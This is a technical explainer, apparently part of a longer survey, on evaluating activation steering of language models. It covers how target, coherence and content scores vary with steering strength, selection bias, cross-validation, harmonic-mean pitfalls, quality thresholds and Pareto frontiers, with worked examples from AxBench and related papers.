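Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived how scores should change with α in a simplified model. They assume that the vocabulary divides into separate sets of tokens, one per concept, and that each context contains tokens from only one set. A token has one probability in contexts that share its concept and a lower one in all others. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly and maps activations to predictions in a single linear step. The steering vector is a difference of means. The researchers acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

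Under these assumptions, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p_α(z) = p(z) × exp(α M(z)) / Σ p(z') × exp(α M(z'))

Here p(z) is the unsteered probability of token z in the current context, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. M(z) is the token's log-odds, which is the average of log p(z) over the contexts with the concept minus the average over the contexts without it.

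Suppose a vocabulary has only four words. In texts about the sea, the next word is "sea" with probability 0.32, "wave" with 0.48, and "pot" or "soil" with 0.10 each. In texts about gardening, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.16, 0.40 and 0.40. Steering from gardening towards the sea at strength α multiplies "sea" by 8^α, because 0.32 / 0.04 = 8. It multiplies "wave" by 3^α and divides "pot" and "soil" by 4^α. The table shows the next-word probabilities in a gardening text.

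| α | "sea" | "wave" | "pot" or "soil" | Both sea words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 35% | 51% | 49% |
| 1 | 32% | 48% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 63% | 36% | 1% | 99% |
| 4 | 93% | 7% | below 0.1% | above 99.9% |

The last column follows the S-shaped (sigmoid) curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive for the target concept, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near its maximum. Among the individual words, "wave" peaks just above α = 1 and then declines, while "sea" keeps rising because it has the highest log-odds. The researchers prove that most tokens rise and then fall, like "wave", and that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it.

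Between α = 2 and α = 4, the share of sea words barely changes, but the model goes from mixing two words to repeating one of them. A plot of the target score alone would not show this collapse.

The theory gives two patterns for other concepts. If all of a concept's words have lower log-odds than the rest of the vocabulary, as "pot" and "soil" do, its probability falls steadily as α grows. A concept with neither the highest nor the lowest log-odds behaves less predictably. If the four-word vocabulary also contained words about music, steering from gardening towards the sea would make the music words more likely at first, because their main competitors lose probability. At large strengths in either direction, their probability would fall towards zero. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this as a return to the unsteered value, but under their formula the concept loses all of its original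 probability.) Moderate steering can therefore introduce unrequested topics, which a judge that looks only for the target will not report.

The theory also covers the model's loss, the average of −log p for the word that actually comes next. Near α = 0,

increase in loss ≈ ½ × α² × (average variance of M)

where the variance is over the words the model expects in each context. The formula has no term in α itself, so weak steering costs very little, and doubling the strength quadruples the cost. If sea and gardening texts are equally common in the example, the increase is about 0.007 at α = 0.1 and 0.027 at α = 0.2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always degrades overall performance. That is true of predicting ordinary text, but a model steered towards the sea is supposed to predict ordinary text less well. The loss therefore mixes intended change with damage, and a judge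 still has to score coherence.

In this simplified model the loss grows without limit. Real transformers rescale their activations before each step of computation, so a very large steering vector outweighs everything else in them. The model's predictions then stop depending on the prompt, and the loss levels off. Testing strengths far beyond breakdown therefore uses compute without adding information.

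Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters. The loss consistently followed the predicted curve and plateau. The target curve was S-shaped more often than not, but it was cleaner for joy than for lying, and worse when the researchers steered early layers. Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. In one such curve, from steering Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which were accepted because the judge's prompt counted any word linked to the concept. A stricter prompt with counterexamples removed most of the early spike. An odd bump in a target curve is therefore a reason to read the outputs before looking for an explanation inside the model.

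Shafran and Geva's measurements suggest that coherence eventually fails because strong steering moves probability to words the context does not support. They compared each model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. At strengths that kept fluency at 80% of the maximum score, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely without steering, so steering mostly reshuffled words that fitted the context. Much probability moved to unsupported words only at strengths of 10 or more, where fluency was below 60%, and mainly in Llama and Mistral.

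### Changes in length and repetition

The three scores can stay high while other properties of the text change. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama uniformly towards compassion, the average response grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so many responses probably reached it, and the increase might have been larger without it. Steering towards honesty did not change the length, and the selective methods did not lengthen responses beyond the baseline.

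The coherence judge in that study rated fluency, structure, grammar and relevance. Its rubric didn't penalise length, so an answer could become three times as long, and take the user longer to read, without losing points. Length also distorts other measures, including the type-token ratio, and capping it can cut off an answer before the part that matters. Herbster and colleagues calculated their loss measure on only the first 50 tokens of each response to keep the comparison fair, but this misses any damage that appears later.

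A model can also repeat itself across a conversation without lowering its coherence score, because each reply can be coherent on its own while repeating the one before. Herbster and colleagues ran five-turn conversations in which a simulated user questioned the steered model about its mistakes. All three methods kept honesty and coherence close to the honest baseline, but uniform steering reused the most sentences from earlier turns. It also lowered scores on three tests of general ability, including MMLU, at the strengths that had met the coherence requirement.

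A sweep can catch most of this without a judge by recording the average answer length, the share of answers that hit the token limit, and the number of repeated phrases at each strength.

### Choosing a strength on held-out prompts

Many papers then pick one strength from the sweep. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength before the text clearly degenerates, then choosing the strength below it that produces the most of the target concept while keeping quality loss within a fixed limit. Herbster and colleagues similarly choose the setting with the highest target score among those that keep at least 90% of the baseline's coherence.

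Choosing a strength and reporting its score on the same prompts makes the result look better than it is. If 14 strengths were equally good and each average score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score would exceed its true value by 0.17 on average. In practice the bias is smaller because every strength uses the same prompts, which makes the errors related, but it still grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of prompts. Herbster and colleagues swept 80 layers and five strengths for uniform steering, 400 combinations, and appear to have reported the best settings' scores on the same 40 compassion prompts or 112 honesty prompts. The chosen compassion setting had a coherence of 87 against a threshold of about 85, a margin that new prompts could erase. For honesty, they also tested the selective methods on a separate benchmark,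 and the gains remained.

Shafran and Geva avoid the problem with five-fold cross-validation over their 16 test prompts, which are neutral sentence openings. In general, the procedure works as follows:

1. Generate and score outputs for every prompt at every strength.
2. Divide the prompts into five groups and set one aside.
3. Find the strength with the best average score on the other four groups.
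4. Record how that strength scores on the group set aside.
5. Repeat until each group has been set aside once, then average the five results.

In each round, the strength is tested on prompts that were not used to choose it. The method needs no extra generation because the scores from the first step serve all five rounds. The rounds may select different strengths, so it is useful to report all five. Strengths of 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4 suggest a stable optimum, while 1, 8, 3, 20 and 2 suggest that the choice is mostly noise. With 16 prompts, each choice rests on only 12 or 13 of them. Shafran and Geva also optimised the harmonic mean of concept and fluency, with no measure of content, so their procedure could select a strength at which the text is fluent and on target but has drifted from its opening.

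AxBench uses a simpler single split, choosing the strength on some instructions and scoring it on others. If the chosen strength is meant to work for new concepts too, the evaluator has to hold out concepts as well as prompts. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a component that turns a one-sentence description into a steering signal, fitting it on concepts that don't appear in the evaluation.

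Scherbakov and colleagues publish more of the sweep. They run the same grid for every concept and show the average score for each combination of layer and strength. Their best combinations reach 1.27 out of 2 for Llama, 1.24 for Qwen and 1.18 for Gemma. Selection bias hardly affects these figures, because each average covers nearly 50,000 answers and each model has one setting for all concepts. But a shared setting will be too weak for some concepts and too strong for others. The published grid also shows only the harmonic mean of the three scores.

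A more useful table has one row for each strength and separate columns for target fidelity, coherence, content preservation, length and repetition. Cross-validation estimates how well a method does under one rule for choosing the strength, but with the full table, a reader who needs higher coherence than the researchers required can apply a different rule without regenerating any text.

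## What a single score hides

Most papers reduce a strength sweep to one number per method. The usual choices are the highest target fidelity at any strength, the highest harmonic mean of all measures at any strength, and the highest target fidelity among the strengths that meet a quality threshold. Which method ranks first can depend on this choice, even when the outputs are the same.

### Peak fidelity

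Peak fidelity doesn't measure the quality of the text at the strength where the peak occurs. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that the instruction-following score fell steadily for every method as they increased the steering strength. At the later layers they steered, the concept score rose almost throughout. Choosing the strength by peak fidelity at those layers would therefore mean using roughly the strongest setting tested, where the answers were least relevant.

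Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) report both a peak score and a joint score in *Retrieval is Enough*. They had a language-model agent write closely matched sentences with and without each concept, and used the difference between their mean activations as the steering vector. They compared these vectors with ones from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few for any token. Another language model usually labels each feature, and adding the feature's direction should steer the model towards what the label describes. The researchers steered Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, towards ten AxBench concepts, and GPT-5-mini rated the outputs. The joint score is AxBench's harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores, and both the peak and joint scores run from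 0 to 2.

| Vectors | Best concept relevance | Best joint score |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| From the sparse autoencoder | 0.42 | 0.02 |

The agent's vectors scored nearly twice as high on concept relevance and ten times as high on the joint score. The tenfold figure is imprecise, because a score that rounds to 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so the true ratio is between about 8 and 14. Each figure also averages the best value for each concept, so the relevance and joint scores may come from different steering strengths.

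The target score can also rise while quality falls within a single method. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* introduces a method that removes from a steering vector the directions along which other concepts also vary. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the method's on-concept score rose from 95% to 98%, while the share of replies that were both on-concept and fluent fell from 93% to 80%. If both figures count replies in the same way, the share that were on-concept but not fluent grew from 2% to 18%.

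Conversely, a content-preservation score alone can favor text that hasn't been changed at all. Pang (2019), in *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, compared systems that rewrite reviews to reverse their sentiment, using BLEU to measure word overlap with human rewrites. The best system scored 22.5. The unchanged reviews scored 31.4, although a classifier found the target sentiment in only 2.4% of them.

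### How AxBench produces its score

The harmonic mean avoids both mistakes, and AxBench is the best-known steering benchmark that uses it. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features so that the autoencoders would have a direction for each one. They tested 500 concepts at each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. Difference of means and the other supervised methods used these 144 examples for training.

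To test steering, the researchers drew ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a set of chatbot requests, and generated responses of up to 128 tokens to each instruction at 14 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini scored each response for concept, instruction and fluency, and the researchers combined the three scores with the harmonic mean. They used five instructions to choose the best strength for each method and concept, and reported the score on the other five. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to choose, so they scored one output per test instruction for those methods.

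| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

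ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction per concept, trained both to recognise the concept and to make responses containing it more probable. Its average of 0.543 hides how much its gap to prompting varies. It trails prompting by only 0.07 at layer 10 of the small model but by 0.67 at layer 31 of the large model, partly because prompting improves greatly with model size.

The averages also give little sense of what typical outputs look like. With scores of 0, 1 or 2, the harmonic mean of three can take only five values:

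| Scores, in any order | Overall |
|---|---|
| Any score of 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 |

No response can score between 0 and 1, so an average of 0.165 for the sparse autoencoder means that between 8% and 17% of its outputs avoided a zero on all three measures and the rest scored 0. The lower bound assumes that every successful output scored 2, and the upper bound that every one scored 1. The same reasoning gives 12% to 24% for difference of means, 27% to 54% for ReFT-r1 and 45% to 89% for prompting. In *Retrieval is Enough*, at most 20% of outputs from the agent's vectors passed, and at most about 2% of those from the sparse autoencoder.

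The sparse autoencoder's failures were also concentrated in particular concepts. Wu and colleagues report how often each method beat the sparse autoencoder on a concept, counting a tie as half a win. One weak method, a vector trained only to make the example responses more probable, averaged 0.001 at layer 20 of the small model, so it must have scored zero on nearly all 500 concepts. On those concepts, it could tie with the sparse autoencoder only where both scored zero. Its win rate was 32%, nearly all from ties, which implies that the sparse autoencoder scored zero on about 64% of the concepts. The sparse autoencoder's published average of 0.151 therefore combines zeros on about 320 concepts with an average of about 0.42 on the other 180.

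The overall score doesn't distinguish weak steering from excessive steering, as the basil answers showed. Wu and colleagues also plot the three scores separately at each method's chosen strength, and the concept score against the instruction score across the sweep. Among the steering methods, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at any given instruction score, so its lead over the others doesn't depend on how a reader weighs those two measures. A reader couldn't conclude this from the overall scores alone. That plot omits fluency, so a reader who cares most about fluency still needs the separate scores.

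### Equal scores for different failures

Suppose that one response scores 2 for concept, 1 for instruction and 1 for fluency, and another scores 1, 1 and 2. Both get

3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.2

The response with scores of 2, 1 and 1 expresses the target strongly but is awkwardly written, so a lower steering strength might improve it. The response with scores of 1, 1 and 2 reads well but barely shows the target, so a higher strength might help. An engineer who saw only the combined score of 1.2 for each response would not know whether to raise or lower the strength.

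Real outputs show the same ambiguity. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes examples of Gemma 2 9B steered with sparse-autoencoder features, along with the judge's ratings.

| Target | Request | Response | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | Make holidays more eco-friendly | Sensible advice about shoes | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
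| Ornithology | The history of Walt Disney | A life story in which Disney is a bird | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alcohol | "Good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then a warning about drinking | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dinosaur | Names for a channel about applying to graduate school | Names for a dinosaur channel | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each of the three zeros has a different cause. The guide to Beijing abandons the request, and the advice about shoes leaves out the target concept. The Disney biography is full of finches and thrushes, so its concept score of 0 looks like the judge's mistake. The two responses that scored 1.5 also differ. The answer about French is correct, while the list of dinosaur names ignores what the channel is about. The judge still gave the list full marks for the instruction, perhaps because AxBench's rubric only requires the response to be related to the request.

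### The reply in defence of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen published these examples in a partial rebuttal of AxBench, where they argue that sparse autoencoders did badly on the benchmark because the features had poor labels. AxBench used labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, where a language model had written most of them from texts that activate each feature. Wu and colleagues had themselves partly blamed the labels.

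The rebuttal's labels are topic tags, such as "baseball", that users of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange give their posts. For each feature and tag, the researchers measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little apparent influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. They steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, at 20 strengths, with 20 instructions per feature.

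On several of the Stack Exchange sites, the overall score came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, about 0.6 on that model. Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. This is plausible for difference of means, which scored 0.322 and 0.158 in AxBench, but they acknowledge that prompting still did better.

Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with LoRA also mixes two sets of concepts. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's concepts, which include descriptions such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". The new tags are simpler, and prompting also did better on them, so the new test was probably easier. The fair comparison is with prompting on the same tags. They also evaluated only the features that best matched a tag, so their result applies to concepts for which someone has already found a good feature.

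Better matching is a more likely cause of the gain than two other differences from AxBench, since the selected features steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels. The first difference is steering strength, which Jørgensen and Hansen say Wu and colleagues kept the same for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for every concept. The second is that Jørgensen and Hansen set a feature's activation to a fixed value instead of adding a vector. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the sparse autoencoders' average fell from 0.165 to 0.088. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with their approach.

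The separate scores show where the steered model still trails prompting, which the overall score cannot. With the new tags, its concept score nearly matched that of prompting but its overall score remained lower, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful for products than for research into what a feature represents.

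### Averaging before or after combining

A harmonic mean can also mislead if researchers average each measure over all outputs first. Suppose that a method produces two responses, with scores for concept, instruction and fluency of (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2). One is broken text about the target, and the other is a good answer that ignores it. Each has an overall score of 0, so their average is 0. But the separate averages are 1, 2 and 1, and their harmonic mean is

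3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.2

Averaging each metric across outputs before taking the harmonic mean can produce a respectable score even when every output fails on one of the metrics. The harmonic mean of the averages is never lower than the average of the outputs' harmonic means, and the gap grows when different outputs fail in different ways. This would happen if a steering vector were too strong for half of its prompts and too weak for the rest.

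Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, used the same effect to show how easily a useless system can score well on style transfer. Their baseline copied its input 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style. Every output was fluent, but the copies had the wrong style and the random sentences had the wrong meaning. The researchers compared the baseline with two real systems at turning informal sentences into formal ones and back.

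The paper combines style accuracy, similarity of meaning and fluency in two ways. The first is the geometric mean of their averages. The second multiplies the three scores for each sentence before averaging, so a sentence in the wrong style or with poor grammar scores 0. Because these formulas differ in more than the order of averaging, the table adds a middle column that multiplies the published averages. All scores are percentages.

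| System | Geometric mean of averages | Product of averages | Average of each sentence's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 20.4 | 7.3 |
| Machine-translation model (2019) | 58.7 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Latent-sequence model (2020) | 58.5 | 20.0 | 18.6 |

The useless baseline scores slightly higher than the real systems in both columns that average first. Scoring sentence by sentence cuts its product by nearly two thirds but barely changes theirs. The middle column uses the same formula but averages first, so the order of averaging causes the drop. On a second dataset, for converting between Shakespeare and modern English, the baseline's geometric mean was 51.6, between the real systems' 50.8 and 53.5. When scored sentence by sentence, the baseline got 4.1 and the real systems got 14.6 and 16.3.

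Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 23 earlier papers. Only five combined the three measures, and only three did so sentence by sentence. AxBench combines the scores for each response, so the copying trick would fail there. Separate averages are useful for diagnosis, but a reader cannot recover the joint score from them. For example, averages of 1, 2 and 1 are compatible with a joint score of either 0 or 1.2. A paper therefore has to publish both the joint score and the separate averages.

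### Best fidelity above a threshold

A threshold makes the compromise explicit, but the ranking of methods can depend on where the evaluator sets it. In this invented example, two methods are each tested at three steering strengths, and both measures range from 0 to 100.

| Strength | Method A: target | Method A: quality | Method B: target | Method B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 95 | 50 | 92 |
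| Medium | 70 | 88 | 74 | 84 |
| High | 75 | 70 | 90 | 78 |

At a threshold of 90, method A beats method B by 60 to 50, and at 85 it wins by 70 to 50. At 80, method B wins by 74 to 70, and at 75 by 90 to 70. The winner depends on the threshold, so a paper that reported only the result at 85 would give a false impression of a clear winner.

The large gap at 85 also comes partly from the coarse grid of strengths. Method B's medium strength misses the threshold by one point, so its score drops back to that of the low strength. If the scores changed evenly between strengths, both methods would reach a target score of about 71 at a quality of exactly 85, and the 20-point lead would disappear. Slight noise in the quality scores can have the same effect near a threshold.

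For personality traits and emotions, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports the highest target score for which fluency and relevance are both above 85%. For AxBench's topics, it reports the harmonic mean. Its results include scores for Gemma 2 9B. Angular Steering rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them.

| Method | AxBench topics (0 to 2) | Personality (0 to 100) | Emotion (0 to 100) |
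|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Angular Steering | 0.25 | 62.8 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive covariance | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting is the best method on topics but does worse than difference of means on personality and emotion. The targets and the summary both change between these results, so the table can't show how much of the reversal comes from the threshold. But thresholds tend to favour steering, because an evaluator can raise the steering strength until quality is only just acceptable. A prompt has one operating point and gets no credit for quality beyond the threshold.

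The researchers report that contrastive covariance keeps its lead over the other steering methods at other thresholds, which is good evidence that it ranks first. They don't report whether the order of the remaining methods also holds. Angular Steering's low emotion score, only 4 points above the unsteered model's, is also ambiguous. The method may hardly change the text at any strength, or it may produce strong emotion only after the text has fallen below the threshold, and the table would look the same in both cases.

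A threshold on average quality can also let bad outputs through. An average fluency of 85 could mean that every answer is slightly awkward, or that 85% are perfect and 15% are gibberish. Applying the threshold to each output removes this ambiguity. For example, the same paper reports the share of replies in its long conversations that are both on-concept and fluent, although this measure doesn't check whether each reply answers the question.

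### What a single score is good for

Choosing a steering strength automatically requires a rule for ranking the operating points, and a harmonic mean is a reasonable one. A single score also makes it practical to screen a dozen methods on hundreds of concepts, as Wu and colleagues did. Large differences within one experiment are fairly safe to interpret. For example, prompting beat the sparse autoencoder on 94.5% of AxBench's concepts, counting ties as half a win, and no plausible change to the formula would reverse that result.

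Comparing scores between papers is much riskier, even when they use the same benchmark, formula and model. These AxBench-style scores for Gemma 2 9B come from three sources, each with its own judge and selection of concepts.

| Method | Wu and colleagues | *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* | Balasubramanian and Feizi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 and 1.072 | 1.03 | not reported |
| Difference of means | 0.322 and 0.158 | 0.48 | not reported |
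| Sparse autoencoder | 0.191 and 0.140 | not reported | 0.02 |
| No steering | not reported | 0.17 | not reported |

The scores for prompting agree closely. Those for difference of means vary threefold and those for sparse autoencoders nearly tenfold, partly because steering also depends on the layer and the choice of strengths. The unsteered model's 0.17 is about as high as Wu and colleagues' scores for sparse autoencoders. The comparison is rough, because the 0.17 comes from a different judge and only 50 concepts, but it raises the possibility that much of the sparse autoencoders' score came from concepts that would have appeared without steering. AxBench's main table has no unsteered row with which to check this.

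A single score is most meaningful when its formula reflects what users want. Pang notes that the geometric mean treats equal percentage changes as equally important, although one measure may range from 0.4 to 0.6 on a dataset and another from 0.8 to 0.9. He proposes asking people which of two outputs they prefer and fitting the formula to their answers, preferably for each dataset separately. For steering, this would mean collecting preferences between weakly and strongly steered answers to the same request. A team building a playful chatbot might then accept a loss of fluency that a team writing medical advice would reject, so the two teams would choose different strengths from the same sweep.

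## Drawing and reading a Pareto frontier

A strength sweep produces a table of operating points, and different readers will want different rows. A Pareto frontier leaves out only the rows that are worse than some other row on at least one metric and better on none. An evaluator can find it without weighting the metrics or setting a quality threshold, and so can publish it without knowing what readers will prefer.

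### Dominance

One operating point dominates another if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. For measures where lower is better, such as toxicity, the comparison runs the other way. The frontier consists of the points that no other point dominates. The evaluator can find it as follows:

1. List the operating points of every method, including the unsteered model, with their average scores on the same prompts.
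2. Compare one point with all the others, and mark it if any of them dominates it.
3. Repeat this for every point. The unmarked points form the frontier.
4. Plot the marked points too, in a paler colour, so that readers can see how far behind they are.

With only two measures, the evaluator can find the frontier more quickly by sorting the points from highest to lowest target fidelity, breaking ties by higher quality, and keeping only the points whose quality is higher than that of every point before them.

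The invented example below scores a steering vector at five strengths and two prompts from 0 to 2 on each measure. Strength 0 is the unsteered model.

| Operating point | Target fidelity | Coherence | Content preservation | Harmonic mean | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.50 | none |
| Strength 1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.08 | Prompt A |
| Strength 2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.36 | Prompt B |
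| Strength 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.16 | none |
| Strength 4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.59 | none |
| Prompt A | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.44 | none |
| Prompt B | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.51 | none |

The harmonic means come from the averaged scores, not from individual outputs. Steering has its highest harmonic mean, 1.36, at strength 2, but Prompt B dominates that point and has a harmonic mean of 1.51. A paper that chose the steering strength by harmonic mean would therefore report steering only at a dominated point. It would omit strengths 3 and 4, where the outputs show the target more strongly than they do with either prompt.

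The frontier shows that the method with the higher fidelity depends on the quality threshold. If coherence and content must both reach 1.5, the best prompt has a fidelity of 1.3 and the best steering strength 1.1. If both need only reach 1.0, the best steering strength has a fidelity of 1.5 and the best prompt 1.3.

Being on the frontier is only a weak reason to choose a setting. A point that alone has the highest score on any one measure is always on the frontier, however low its other scores are. Strength 4 therefore qualifies on its target score although its text barely makes sense, and the unsteered model qualifies on its content score of 1.9 although it hardly shows the target.

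### Showing three measures on a flat chart

If an evaluator charts each pair of measures separately, a point can look bad in every chart and still be a good choice. Suppose four points score (1.4, 1.4, 1.4), (1.6, 1.6, 0.4), (1.6, 0.4, 1.6) and (0.4, 1.6, 1.6). In each chart, one of the other points beats the balanced point on both axes. But no other point dominates it on all three measures, and it is the only one without a serious failure. The evaluator should therefore find the frontier using all three measures, then mark its members in each pairwise chart.

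The alternative is a single chart with target fidelity on one axis and the lower of the coherence and content scores on the other. This suits steering because a text that fails on either measure is of little use, but it hides differences in the higher score. For example, a point with fidelity, coherence and content scores of (1.0, 1.9, 1.2) looks worse than one with (1.1, 1.3, 1.3), because the chart compares 1.2 with 1.3 and omits the first point's much higher coherence.

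Averaging fluency and relevance is riskier than taking their minimum, because a high score can hide a low one. A fluency of 90 and a relevance of 30 average 60. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* describes the quality axis of its personality and emotion charts as the minimum of the two scores in the captions but as the mean in the text. For AxBench's topics, it plots only fluency on that axis, so a point could score well on both axes even if the outputs ignored the request.

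### Comparing methods at matched quality

Two methods are easiest to compare where their quality is equal. In the example, strength 2 and Prompt B both have a lower quality score of 1.5, and Prompt B's fidelity is 0.2 higher. When no two points have the same quality, the evaluator can match the methods on fidelity instead and compare quality.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, had to compare methods this way because their technique changes the effect of a given steering strength. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on one billion activations from a language model. After steering, they mix each activation with noise in equal parts and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This moves the activation back towards the range the language model normally produces,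 while keeping much of the steering effect.

The researchers varied the steering strength with and without this correction and plotted concept scores against fluency. The corrected frontier was further out for 500 sparse-autoencoder features, three personality traits, and positive and negative sentiment. They also published pairs of outputs with similar fluency. For an "evil" persona, a strength of 2 without the correction and 3 with it both gave a fluency of 34 out of 100. Comparing outputs at equal strength would have mixed the benefit of the correction with the effect of weaker or stronger steering.

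The fluency at which two methods are matched also matters. At a fluency of 34, one of the uncorrected replies begins "As a beholder of the world's most supreme knowledge" and never becomes a full sentence. An advantage among texts that bad matters less to users than one at a fluency of 80. Similarly, when Luo and colleagues show that larger diffusion models improve steering, they average over strengths at which the added vector is at least as long as a typical activation. They chose this range because the correction helps most there, so the result doesn't describe weaker steering.

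Matching also depends on the quality measure. For sentiment, the paired examples share a fluency score of 2.6, evidently the negative log-likelihood (the logarithm of perplexity) from the sentiment charts. Without the correction, the model wrote "I was a very good student" three times in a row. With it, the model wrote a sensible sentence about a childhood fascination with a story. The second text is clearly more fluent, even though the two are equally predictable. The charts for features and traits use LLM judges and should be less prone to this error.

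None of these charts measures content preservation. One prompt asked the model to solve x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 while a feature for proper nouns and significant dates was active. The uncorrected model produced a list of lettered number pairs. The corrected model invented a history of the "supercomputer equation" with dates, which fits the feature much better. Neither gave the answer, x = 4. The model was trained only to continue text, so a wrong answer is not surprising, but the chart would look the same if the correction had made the responses less relevant.

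Quality thresholds can also change which concepts the comparison covers, because some methods can't meet a strict threshold at any strength for a given concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* provides an example. The table shows improvement over the unsteered model on AxBench's topics, averaged over three models, when fluency and instruction scores must both reach a minimum on the 0-to-2 scale. Each column includes only the concepts for which every method qualified on every model. Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each entry of the activations to resemble those of target texts, and the PCA method builds its vector from the main directions along which the target texts vary.

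| Minimum score | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts compared | 50 | 45 | 32 | 11 |
| Contrastive covariance | +368% | +193% | +184% | +91% |
| Linear-AcT | +182% | +128% | +138% | +74% |
| PCA | +180% | +96% | +119% | +87% |

For a fixed set of concepts, a stricter threshold cannot raise the best score, because it only removes strengths. PCA's rise from 96% to 119% comes entirely from the 13 concepts that dropped out. At a threshold of 1.7, no concepts remain. Missing cases also complicate the personality results, where Linear-AcT overtakes contrastive covariance, 25% to 17%, at a threshold of 90 out of 100. On one of the three models, Linear-AcT had no qualifying strength for one of the five traits, so its average covers only the other four. The reversal may still be partly real, since Linear-AcT is also ahead in a narrow band of very high quality on the researchers'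 frontier charts.

### Estimating scores between tested strengths

A line between two points on the chart is an estimate, so the evaluator should draw it differently from the measurements. In the example, a straight line between strengths 2 and 3 gives a coherence of 1.35 and a content score of 1.25 at a fidelity of 1.3. Prompt B has the same fidelity but scores 1.8 on coherence and 1.5 on content. If the estimate is right, the prompt remains the better choice until the required quality falls to about 1.25. Based on the tested points alone, the switch to steering comes at 1.0, because strength 3 is the first steering point to beat the prompt on fidelity.

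Actual results may not follow the line, because fidelity tends to rise along an S-shaped curve and coherence can collapse within a short range of strengths. The estimate would be too low if coherence at strength 2.5 were still 1.6, and too high if it had already fallen to 1.1. Running strength 2.5 would give the actual value. Extra runs like this are most useful where two methods' curves cross.

The straight line between two points is exact in one case, when a system chooses randomly between their two strengths. If it used strength 2 for a random half of requests and strength 3 for the rest, its average scores would fall midway between the two points. But users would get a mixture of mild and strong answers, none of which need resemble the midpoint, so they may not want such a system.

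The most cautious way to draw the frontier is as a staircase. At each quality level, the evaluator credits a method with the highest fidelity among its tested points that reach that level, without interpolating between points. This penalises coarse grids, but it shows only results the method has achieved.

### Area and volume under the frontier

Researchers can summarise a staircase by the area beneath it. They choose a reference point, usually the worst acceptable score on each axis, and measure the region from that point that at least one operating point equals or beats. With three measures the region is a volume, and both area and volume are called hypervolume. A larger hypervolume means the method offers better combinations of scores.

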